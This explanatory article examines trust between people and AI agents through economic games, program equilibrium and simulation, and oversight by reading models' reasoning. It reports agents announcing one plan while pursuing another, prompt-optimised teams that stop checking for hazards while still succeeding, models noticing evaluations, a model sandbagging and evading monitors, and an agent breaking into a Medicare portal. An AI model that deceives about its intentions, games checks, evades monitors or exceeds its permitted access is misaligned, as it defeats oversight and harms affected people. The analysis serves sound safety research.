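With a query cost of 0.10, the boundary is 0.45. A model with a 40 per cent share would gain 0.40 by helping and give up 0.45, so it would lose 0.05 overall while its partner gained 0.60. In the example game, B's share of the gain from rolling is zero, so a model that kept to this boundary wouldn't roll.

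Three models stayed close to the boundary. Malenfant varied the share at each of nine costs and found the point at which each model began to help more than half the time. On average, that point was 0.013 away from the prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never helped when helping would have lowered its payoff by 0.05, and always helped when it would have raised its payoff by 0.05. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 had no such point because they helped more than half the time at every share and cost.

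Some models helped even when doing so lowered their own payoff. Fable 5 helped in 97.9 per cent of these cases and Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. Both correctly answered every question about which choice had the higher payoff, so they hadn't misunderstood the payoffs. In some of their explanations, they acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent away from the unsafe option. Opus helped in only 14.8 per cent of cases just below the boundary where helping becomes profitable, much less than in the unprofitable cases overall, so it wasn't just weighing its own loss against its partner's gain.

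Fable 5 was the most generous model in the first test, but its generosity didn't carry over to the full game, in which two copies of a model played without a script. It made the query in 55.6 per cent of cases when the query was free, in 5.6 per cent when it cost 0.15, and never when it cost 0.40. Its teams never succeeded, whatever the query cost. With equal shares, a selfish agent would stop helping once the query cost more than 0.15, although both agents would still gain from helping each other at any cost below 0.30. Sol had followed self-interest almost perfectly in the first test but went well beyond it here, helping in 98.9 per cent of cases at a cost of 0.15, 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4.4 per cent at 0.40.

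Malenfant also found that a good result doesn't prove that anyone made the effort, unlike in the example game, where a payment of $12 proves that B rolled. An automatic method for improving prompts raised the success rate of Muse's teams from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but they made the query in only 0.3 per cent of cases, down from 51.1 per cent. An operator who saw only the success rate would have believed that the agents were checking for hazards. In the standard version of the game, the unsafe option always has the highest visible value, and the new prompt relied on this pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

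### From stated payoffs to real work

The percentages from these games probably don't transfer to agents that book travel, write software or negotiate on a company's behalf. Shi and colleagues themselves warn against treating the rates in *When Agents Lie* as estimates for deployed systems. In both of their experiments, they told the models to maximise their own payouts, so a model that kept a promise that reduced its payout was disobeying its instructions. A high deviation rate may therefore show obedience to the experimenter as much as indifference to promises. Agents told to keep their commitments might behave quite differently, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

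Real work rarely comes with a payoff table. An agent that tells another "I'll check the figures before you send them" has to work out for itself how much effort checking takes, who benefits and whether anybody will notice if it doesn't check. It may also fail through lack of ability, which hardly matters when the task is to name a dish. The games are also well known, so a model may reproduce a textbook answer that it wouldn't think of in an unfamiliar setting. None of the announcement experiments has one agent first decide whether to rely on another, so they don't measure what happens to an agent that has taken that risk.

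The games show that a model can write down one intention and announce another without anybody asking it to deceive, at least when it is instructed to pursue its own payoff. An agent's announcement is therefore not proof of its plan. Whether agents do what they announce also depends strongly on the incentives, the partners and small features of the set-up, so an operator can test agents with the partners and instructions they will have at work.

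The results are harder to apply to newer models. The three papers on larger models used GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but their designs differ too much to reveal a trend across those models. Greater ability alone does not necessarily make models more or less reliable. All five models in Malenfant's test of private shares could already identify which choice paid more at least 99.7 per cent of the time, yet they behaved very differently from one another. How a newer model acts on the same calculation will depend on how its developer has trained it. The constant switching in Qwen and Granite, however, looks like a quirk of small models, and there is little reason to expect it in larger ones.

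## How well do people and AI agents judge whether to trust each other?

An operator who tests an agent before relying on it is trying to calibrate trust, or match it to the agent's trustworthiness. In the example game, A's trust is calibrated if, of the Bs that A gives a 60 per cent chance of rolling, 60 per cent roll. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) points out that people can lose by trusting AI too much, when they accept its errors, or too little, when they leave a useful system idle.

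A mistaken belief costs A money only if it puts A on the wrong side of the trust threshold, which is 0.5 when Out pays $5.

| A's trust | Bs who roll | A's choice | A's average | A's average from the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | In | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.2 | 80% | Out | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| 0.6 | 95% | In | $9.50 | $5.00 |

Over-trust in the first row and under-trust in the second each cost A $3. The A in the third row is badly wrong about the Bs but loses nothing. If Out paid $7, the threshold would be 0.7, and the same mistake would lead A to choose Out and lose $2.50.

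Over-trust moves money from A to B, who averages $13.20 in the first row. Under-trust hurts both players, and B gets $5 in the second row instead of an average of $10.80. Under-trust is also harder to correct, because an A who stays Out learns nothing about the Bs, while an A who keeps choosing In will see a run of $0 payoffs and reconsider.

An A can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which Bs will roll. If 60 out of 100 Bs always roll and 40 never do, an A who gives every B a 0.6 probability of rolling is perfectly calibrated and averages $6. An A who could recognise the Bs who always roll would average $8.

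### People relying on an AI

In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that people trusted AI partners in economic games to be about as cooperative as human ones, but were more willing to exploit the AI partners.

In a later and larger experiment, people talked to the AI before playing. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Each person chatted with GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The chatbot came in four versions, which differed in two ways. It either looked like a machine or had a name, a human emoji, an informal tone and varying response times, and it either kept to the facts or was warm and asked friendly questions.

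Everyone then played one round of the investment game as A, with the chatbot as B. They started with 100 points, worth real money. According to the instructions, nobody knew how the AI made its decisions, but it was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who believed this should have sent nothing.

People sent practically the same number of points to the most humanlike version of the chatbot as to the least humanlike one. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2, which is usually considered small. People did rate the most humanlike version 0.39 higher on a five-point scale of humanlikeness, and they sent it more messages. But they didn't rate it as more competent or as having goals closer to their own, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think may explain why they didn't trust it with more points. Their choice not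 to send more seems sensible, since a friendly name is no evidence that a chatbot will return the points.

Some results differed by country. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the humanlike chatbots, while in Japan a version with a human appearance but a factual manner lowered reported trust. Only about 100 people per country used each version, so these differences are tentative. The conversations were also harmless, and people asking for medical or financial advice may respond differently to a warm manner.

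The experiment measured whether design affects people's trust, not whether that trust was justified. Trust may be misplaced even when a design doesn't change it. Checking this would require comparing the points people sent with the points the AI returned.

### What models expect a trustee to return

Yan and colleagues estimated what share of the tripled money each of 20 models expects B to return. A single question won't reveal this, because the answer depends heavily on any examples that come with it. Their method removes the influence of the examples in four steps:

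1. Show the model five past exchanges, in which A sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9 and B returned part of the tripled sums.
2. Ask what fraction the next B will return.
3. Generate five new exchanges at random, with B returning each dollar with a probability equal to the model's answer.
4. Show the model only these new exchanges, ask again, and continue for 30 rounds.

Each answer combines the examples with what the model already expected. Suppose a model expects a return of 40 per cent and gives this as much weight as 25 dollars' worth of examples. The first exchanges involve 75 dollars, of which B returned 80 per cent. The model's answer is

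(0.4 × 25 + 0.8 × 75) / 100 = 0.70.

The next examples therefore show a return of about 70 per cent, and the next answer is about 0.63. After ten rounds the average answer is 0.42, close to the model's original expectation. Yan and colleagues started from nine return rates between 10 and 90 per cent, and the answers usually settled within 20 rounds.

In the experiments that Johnson and Mislin pooled, trustees returned 37.2 per cent on average. GPT-4.1's estimates matched the distribution of human returns most closely. GPT-5.2's and Grok-4.1-Fast's estimates were lower on average. The distributions of estimates from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each had two peaks, as if there were two kinds of trustee.

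Small errors in predicting human returns matter because those returns are so close to the break-even point of one-third. A risk-neutral model that predicted slightly less than a third would send nothing and miss an average gain of $1.16 on $10.

Yan and colleagues call these estimates "trustworthiness priors", but they ask the model to imagine being an economist who predicts what player B will do, so the estimates are closer to the model's trust in other players than to its own trustworthiness. To check whether the two are connected, they had GPT-4.1 play B. Its estimates predicted its own returns with a correlation of 0.823, only slightly better than the 0.817 for a prediction that assumed it would behave like a person, based on human returns.

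GPT-4.1's estimates also depended on how the sender was described. It expected a return of about 18 per cent for a cold and incompetent sender, and about 45 per cent for a warm and competent one. Each dollar sent would bring back 55 cents in the first case and $1.34 in the second. Warmth affected the estimates much more than competence did. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates may reflect how people judge one another, but they didn't test them on people.

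A model's behavior in one round may not carry over to a longer relationship. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared people with older models, including ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude. The models began a one-shot game much as people did, but repaid trust quite differently when the game was repeated.

An AI agent can be dangerous even if its average behavior looks right. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models a designer who delegates to an AI without knowing whether it shares the designer's goals. The misaligned AI sends each message as often as an aligned one would, but in different cases. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants are creditworthy, and an aligned AI recommends exactly those 60. A misaligned AI could recommend the other 40 and only 20 of the creditworthy ones, so someone who only counted recommendations couldn't tell the two apart.

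### Does sending money show an expectation?

When people chose In, this didn't prove that they expected B to roll, and language models raise the same problem in a different form.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed a model's expectations about people and then measured how much money it sent them. They wrote sets of synthetic documents, such as news articles and policy briefs, describing 1,625 ways of using AI assistants. In one set most users wanted to help others, and in another most wanted to exploit them. They trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on these documents and called the results prosocial and antisocial models. Each model could then send up to $10 in the investment game. In answer to a separate question, it estimated how much it would get back if it sent the full $10.

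When it had no information about the other player's record, the antisocial model expected less back and sent less to people. The table shows the average amounts sent when the models also saw ten of the other player's past exchanges. In some versions, a random device set the amount returned, and the other player kept the rest.

| Past returns | Who decides the return | Prosocial model sends | Antisocial model sends |
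|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | A person | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Generous | A user of AI assistants | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Generous | A random device | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Exploitative | A person | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Exploitative | A random device | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial model sent almost nothing to a person with a bad record but most of its money to a device with the same record. If the record predicted future returns, both were bad bets. The model was more cautious with the person than with the device, which resembles the betrayal aversion that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found in human players. The prosocial model seems too trusting, since it sent $4.3 to someone who had returned little in ten exchanges, yet it sent nothing after seeing only three such exchanges.

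For AI users with generous records, the two models expected similar returns, about $15 for $10, yet one sent less than half as much as the other. The gap was clearer when Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B. With no record of an unfamiliar person, the antisocial version expected slightly more back than the prosocial version ($13.2 against $12.6), but sent $1.1 instead of $3.4. By its own forecast, it would have gained $3.2 by sending the full $10. The Qwen models also sent money when nothing could come back, so part of what they send may be a gift.

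Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, compared three measures of trust between two copies of the same model, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. First, either the copies built a relationship, for instance through three rounds of friendly conversation, or one copy's instructions described a long collaboration. The trusting copy then filled in a questionnaire designed by psychologists about its partner, played investment games, or heard its partner argue against one of its answers.

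A little friendly conversation made GPT-4o report much more trust in its partner but hardly changed how much it invested. All three models became easier to persuade, even though the arguments were identical. When the budget rose from $10 to as much as $100,000, friendly conversation made DeepSeek invest less. Across the different ways of building trust, correlations among the three kinds of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative, so a strategy that raised trust on the questionnaire could lower it on another measure.

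The persuasion result is the most worrying for calibration. A model that changes its answer because of small talk is trusting without evidence, since small talk has no bearing on whether an argument is right. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers partly reflect models' tendency to please whoever they are talking to.

A model can also predict its own transfers badly. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models how traits such as age or openness affect the amount a person sends, then had the models play 50 fictional people with those traits. When the researchers asked directly about dollar amounts, the median correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are rough because some traits had only two or three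 levels to rank. The models also greatly overestimated how much personality would affect transfers.

Mannekote and colleagues then reminded the models of their own predictions before they played. This made both Llama models more consistent, but Gemma's correlation fell from 0.40 to zero. In a repeated game against a partner who returned a fixed amount, most forecasts became less accurate the further ahead the models predicted.

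Neither a transfer nor a stated forecast is enough on its own to show what a model expects. An experimenter can learn more by asking the model for a forecast, removing the possibility of repayment, and replacing the other player with a random device. If the model sends less when repayment is impossible, and its transfers rise and fall with its forecasts, then expectation of repayment is a reasonable explanation for the transfers.

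### Suspicion of ordinary users

Kumar and colleagues also gave their models everyday requests. The antisocial model attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other models. It did the same for 99 per cent of the ambiguous requests, and a history of well-meant requests from the same user did not lower that figure.

The suspicious model gave less help than the original with harmless requests and more with malicious ones, so its suspicion didn't make it safer. It was also less trustworthy. When Kumar and colleagues put one antisocial agent in a fishing simulation with four ordinary ones, none of the 15 groups kept their fish stock going for 12 months. With one prosocial agent instead, 14 of the 15 did.

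The models' beliefs about users shifted even when antisocial documents made up only 1 per cent of the training text. The documents were unusually one-sided, and the experiments used two fairly small open models, so the effect may differ in size in larger systems. But published accounts of how people use AI end up in training data, and a model may start out distrusting someone because of training text about other people.

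### When an AI has to rely on a human promise

Suppose a developer asks a model to confess that it has been cheating on its tasks, and promises to give $1,000 to a cause of the model's choice if it does. The model is player A, because confessing may lead to retraining and the developer decides afterwards whether to pay. The trust threshold applies to the model as it would to anyone else, but only if the model acts as though it has goals that retraining would harm and the money would advance.

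The model has very little evidence about whether a developer will keep a promise to pay. An honest developer, a dishonest one and a researcher running a test could all type the same promise. The model may not remember any earlier dealings with the developer, and the developer could have made up any record of kept promises that the model reads. The model may no longer be running when the payment is due, so it may never find out whether the developer paid.

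Guilt may not help much either. Karpus's results suggest that many people who keep their word to a stranger may feel too little guilt to keep it to software.

Developers could build a reputation by keeping such promises publicly, so that the record appears in later models' training text. But developers also choose that text, and Kumar and colleagues' method could make a model trust people whether or not they deserved it. If one party trains another to trust it, that trust is not evidence that the first party is trustworthy.

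A developer could instead make a commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, defines a credible commitment as one that others believe will be kept. It suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices by carrying out agreed actions under conditions too complex for an ordinary contract. For example, a developer could place the $1,000 with an independent agent that pays out when the model confesses. The model would then have to trust the agent instead of the developer, and its only evidence that the agent existed would still be text.

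### Contracts that an AI could enforce

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose a legal remedy in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider future AI systems that match human abilities, make long-term plans and have goals that people don't share. They argue that humans and such systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other.

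Salib and Goldstein think a right to humane treatment would do little to change this. They would give AI systems some of the economic rights that companies have, including the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long period. Salib and Goldstein argue that this makes peace possible because both sides would gain far more from trade than from war.

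These payoffs are made up to illustrate the argument. Each cell lists the human's payoff first, and v is what each side gains from trade.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3 + v, 3 + v | 0, 4 |
| Humans attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, v is zero and attacking is always better. If v is above 1, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which peace and war are both equilibria because each side does best to keep the peace if the other does and to attack if the other attacks. Keeping the peace is worthwhile if the probability that the other side will do so is above 1/v, which is 0.5 when v is 2 and 0.1 when v is 10. Trade can therefore reduce the amount of trust needed for peace, but not to zero.

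Property rights would also make it possible to fine an AI agent. An agent with its own money could pay damages, so people would have more reason to accept its promises.

This might not be enough. An AI system would have to judge whether legislators would later take the rights away. A right to sue is worth little if the system can't prove what happened. The gains from trade may also disappear if AI systems come to do everything better and more cheaply than people. Salib and Goldstein compare their proposal to the way trade promotes peace between countries, but Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

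Some AI systems may have goals that money can't serve, and others may use their earnings to prepare for the conflict that the rights were meant to prevent. It is also unclear who would be party to a contract when a developer can run thousands of copies of a model, or replace it with a retrained version that has different goals.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make stronger commitments also enables extortion and brinkmanship, because a threat becomes more dangerous when whoever makes it can't back down. Such commitments can also leave people unable to back out when the stakes are high. A promise that a developer could never revoke would give a model good reason to rely on it, but the developer would have to keep it even after discovering that the model had lied to obtain it.

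## Can an AI agent's intention be verified before it acts?

An AI agent is software, so anyone with access to its code can read it, copy it, and run the copy in the situation that the original is about to face. Nobody can do this with a person, such as the friend who has offered to help with the house move. If B is a program, A may be able to find out what B will do before choosing between In and Out, instead of judging B by its record or its announcements.

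### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the paper's version of a game, players submit programs that read one another and then choose the players' actions. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player would gain by submitting a different program.

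Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. Two selfish players who meet only once will both defect. Now suppose they both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The programs match, so they cooperate and each player gets 2. A player who submitted a different program would get at most 1, because the other program would defect, so neither gains by changing programs. This works in a single round, without a contract or a reputation. Tennenholtz turns "I'll cooperate if you will", which seems circular, into an instruction a computer can follow.

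In the example game, only B's program has to be readable. Suppose A's program chooses In if B's program rolls, and Out if it doesn't. A selfish B then gets $10 by submitting a program that rolls and $5 by submitting one that doesn't, so B submits one that rolls.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support, in equilibrium, any payoffs the game makes possible, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that minimum is 1. Some of these equilibria are lopsided. If player 1's program cooperates 60 per cent of the time and player 2's always cooperates, player 1 averages 2.4 and player 2 averages 1.2. Player 2 still has no reason to change programs, because changing would bring it at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source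 Game Theory* (2026) points out, so players who can read each other's code still have to settle on cooperation.

### Cooperating with a different program

The matching rule is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one copy of the program. The comment doesn't change how the program runs, but the two files no longer match, so both programs defect. Agents that two companies wrote separately would never match, even if both agents were willing to cooperate.

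One repair is to have each program look for a proof that the other will cooperate. A program called DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", searches all proofs up to a certain length and cooperates only if it finds such a proof. When two such programs meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb, in a version for searches of limited length, implies that both can still find the proof they need, even if their code differs. But this method requires proving things about the other program, which may never be practical for a large neural network, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer wrote.

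Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed running the other program instead. His program cooperates with a small probability, such as 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. If two copies meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each simulation has a 5 per cent chance of cooperating without running another, so the chain ends after about 20 steps on average. Every program in the chain then copies the cooperation below it, and both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, his program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so the defector's average payoff is 1.10, much less than the 2 it could have got by cooperating.

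Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, except that it responds to the partner's simulated move instead of the partner's last one. The program doesn't require the other side to use the same method. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), programs that simulate can cooperate with programs that search for proofs.

With more than two players, the simulations may never end. In a three-player game, each program has to simulate two others, so with a 5 per cent chance of stopping, each simulation starts 1.9 more on average. The programs can avoid endless simulation by using a shared source of random numbers, so that all the simulations at one level stop together. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that without shared random numbers, programs that simulate can't reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

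### Secrets that a program shows selectively

Players who can read each other's plans may still have private information about their types. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about two countries that are close to war over territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and they fight if Country 2 rejects it. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover where Country 2 is vulnerable to a sneak attack.

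Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 1 and a war costs each side 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, so a weak Country 2 accepts a share of 0.2, while a strong one demands at least 0.6. If Country 1 thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the army is weak, it averages 0.68 by offering 0.2 and only 0.4 by offering 0.6. It therefore offers 0.2, which a strong Country 2 rejects, and the countries fight one time in five.

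A strong Country 2 would like to prove its strength and avoid the war. But if it would lose more from a sneak attack than it could gain from a better split, it won't let the inspectors in. Country 1 could promise not to attack, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it knew where to strike.

Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a program that reveals its owner's private information only to certain other programs. Country 2's program discloses everything if Country 1's program will use the information only to propose the agreed split. Country 2 can rely on this because it can read Country 1's program, which fixes in advance how Country 1 will use what it learns. With such programs, any outcome that wastes nothing can be an equilibrium, as long as each player does at least as well as it would if the others punished it.

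Di Giovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are this transparent. Sharing code might also reveal the secrets stored in it. They suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed computer, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the agents agreed to share. If a copy tried to send out anything more, the computer would delete its contents.

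### Paying for a look

In program equilibrium, all players can read each other's code for free. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study a more limited case in which only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In their example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage her $100,000 savings. Bobble may have told the AI to steal the money, but for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in isolation and see what it does.

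The same analysis works for the example game. Suppose A can learn B's choice in advance for $0.50. An A who simulates then goes In if B is going to roll and stays Out otherwise. Let q be the probability that B rolls. Going In without simulating is worth 10q to A. Simulating is worth 10q + 5(1 − q) − 0.5, because A gets $5 instead of nothing when B isn't going to roll. The two are equal when

5 × (1 − q) = 0.5,

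so q is 0.9. Now let s be the probability that A simulates. B gets $10 by rolling. If B doesn't roll, B gets $5 when A has simulated and $14 when A hasn't, which averages 14 − 9s. This equals $10 when s is 4/9.

So in one equilibrium, B rolls 90 per cent of the time, while A simulates 4/9 of the time and otherwise goes In without simulating. A averages $9 and B averages $10, compared with $5 each when A can't simulate. The table gives the same calculation for other costs.

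| Cost of a simulation | How often B rolls | How often A simulates | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 98% | 44% | $9.80 | $10 |
| $0.50 | 90% | 44% | $9.00 | $10 |
| $1.00 | 80% | 44% | $8.00 | $10 |
| $2.00 | 60% | 44% | $6.00 | $10 |

Cheaper simulation makes B more reliable, but A doesn't simulate any more often, because how often A simulates depends only on B's temptation, which is the same in every row. If simulation costs more than $2.50, A would rather stay Out and this equilibrium disappears.

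B can't be perfectly reliable here, for the same reason that audits after the act were hard to sustain. If B always rolled, A would stop paying $0.50 to simulate, and B could then get away with cheating. A would do better if it could commit to simulating slightly more than 4/9 of the time. B would then always roll, and A would average about $9.78.

The old equilibrium also remains. If A expects B not to roll, A stays Out without paying to check, and B has no reason to change. But Kovařík and colleagues proved that when A's lack of trust in B is the only obstacle to cooperation, a cheap enough simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players.

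In other games, simulation can do harm. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two people could start a business together, and one of them would keep his profits in a password-protected account. If his partner could simulate his choice of password, she would empty the account. He foresees this, so he doesn't join the business, and both lose out. Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it and help the other. In another example, A gets 2 and B gets 1 in equilibrium when A can't simulate B. When A can, there is a second equilibrium where B picks an action that favors B, knowing that A will see it and adapt. A then gets 1 and B gets 2.

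### Is the copy the same as the agent?

All these results assume that the code A reads or runs is the code that will act. Kovařík and colleagues note that B's owner could supply fake code or change the real code after sharing it. *Conditional Recall* (2025) raises the same objection to program equilibrium and adds that A may be unable to inspect the code fully.

Agents built on language models make this harder, because their behaviour depends on their instructions, their tools and whatever they read during a task, as well as on the model. A company can copy most of these for an agent it runs itself, but a customer dealing with another company's agent over the internet usually can't copy any of them.

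Kovařík and colleagues also assume that a simulation predicts B's exact action, including the result of any random choice. A language model's output is usually partly random, so two runs of the same agent can end differently. Suppose A can learn only the probability that B will roll. A goes In if that probability is above 0.5, so a selfish B sets it just above 0.5. On average, B then gets about $12 and A gets barely more than the $5 from staying Out, so even a free simulation would be almost worthless to A.

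The assumption that seems most doubtful for current models is that B can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Suppose a selfish B recognises a simulation with probability d, never mistakes the real game for one, and rolls only when it recognises a simulation. A catches this B with probability s × (1 − d). B is better off simply rolling if

s × (1 − d) ≥ 4/9.

If B recognises 40 per cent of simulations, A has to simulate about three-quarters of the time to deter B. If B recognises more than 5/9 of them (about 56 per cent), A can't deter it even by simulating every time.

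Current models recognise some tests. According to Forkast's account of tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, GPT-6 Astra showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples when it reasoned at length. OpenAI released the model in September 2026. The figure isn't an estimate of d, because a model can notice a test and behave as it would have anyway, or notice it and write nothing about it.

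A good result is less convincing if B can recognise a simulation. Suppose 60 per cent of Bs always roll, and the rest roll only when they recognise a simulation, which they do 41 per cent of the time. If A simulates B once and B rolls, A's trust should rise from 0.6 to 0.79, whereas with an undetectable simulation it would rise to 1. Repeating the simulation helps if B might miss the signs the next time, but not if every test has the same giveaway.

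OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI based the test on an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the permitted target in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra did so in none.

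That is a big improvement, and some of it very likely carries over to real work. But six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider such a result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. Even a model that never fails in 100 independent trials could have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent, which is a lot for an agent that performs millions of tasks.

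### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can monitor this text and flag any mention of a plan to do something forbidden. The private plans in Shi and colleagues' games were the same kind of evidence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

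Astra's chain of thought is less informative than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that don't need much reasoning.

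In most of these tests OpenAI had told Astra to evade its monitors, so the results show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do. Astra's tendencies looked better than Sol's in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

A monitor may raise fewer flags because it learns less from a model's reasoning, even if the model behaves no better. But monitors can also watch what an agent does, and Forkast reports that Astra's actions alone are easier to monitor than Sol's. The fall in flags therefore probably at least partly reflects better behavior, though it would be stronger evidence if the reasoning had stayed as readable as before.

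Monitoring an agent's actions can reveal its intention only after the agent has started to carry it out. That may leave time to stop a task that takes hours, but not one that consists of a single payment.

The more a model controls its written reasoning, the more that reasoning resembles an announcement. If B knows A will read its chain of thought, and B gains from appearing harmless, the text is cheap talk, and a selfish B will write whatever an honest B would. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

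### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how late an agent's actions can come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI was running an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models on a task about medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body. Early on 19 June 2026, it broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

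OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review that covered billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

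The task was ordinary research, so nobody could have predicted the break-in from it alone. The agent turned to the Medicare site only after the first health body had refused it the data, so a simulation might have missed the danger unless it included that refusal. An agent can form a new intention during a task, in response to something its testers never thought of. A monitor reading the agent's reasoning or watching its actions might have caught this intention, but only if it had raised the alarm at the time. OpenAI, not Services Australia, had decided to trust the agent, and other people bore part of the risk.

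### Mediators and contracts

If A can't verify what B intends, changing the game may make B's intention matter less. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such changes with six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma above and a trust game. In the unmodified games, all the models defected throughout.

Two of the methods were repeated play with the same partner and play with new partners whose past behaviour the models could see. In the third, a player could hand its decision to a mediator whose complete plan was public. In the fourth, the players could agree on a contract that moved payoffs between them depending on what they did.

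Mediation is similar to Tennenholtz's program, except that nobody has to read anybody's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each gets 2. If only one delegates, the player who refused faces a defector and gets at most 1.

Contracts work like the fines in the example game. In Tewolde and colleagues' trust game, A and B each get 10 if A invests and B shares the proceeds. If B keeps everything, B gets 20 and A gets nothing. If a contract requires B to pay 11 to A for keeping everything, B is left with 9, less than the 10 from sharing, so a selfish B shares.

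Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation among the more capable models. Repetition was much less effective when the models faced a variety of partners. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated populations in which the more successful models became more common. This selection usually favours defection in the unmodified games, but with the four methods it increased cooperation. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of self-interest, so they seem to have cooperated because the methods made it in their interest, as intended.

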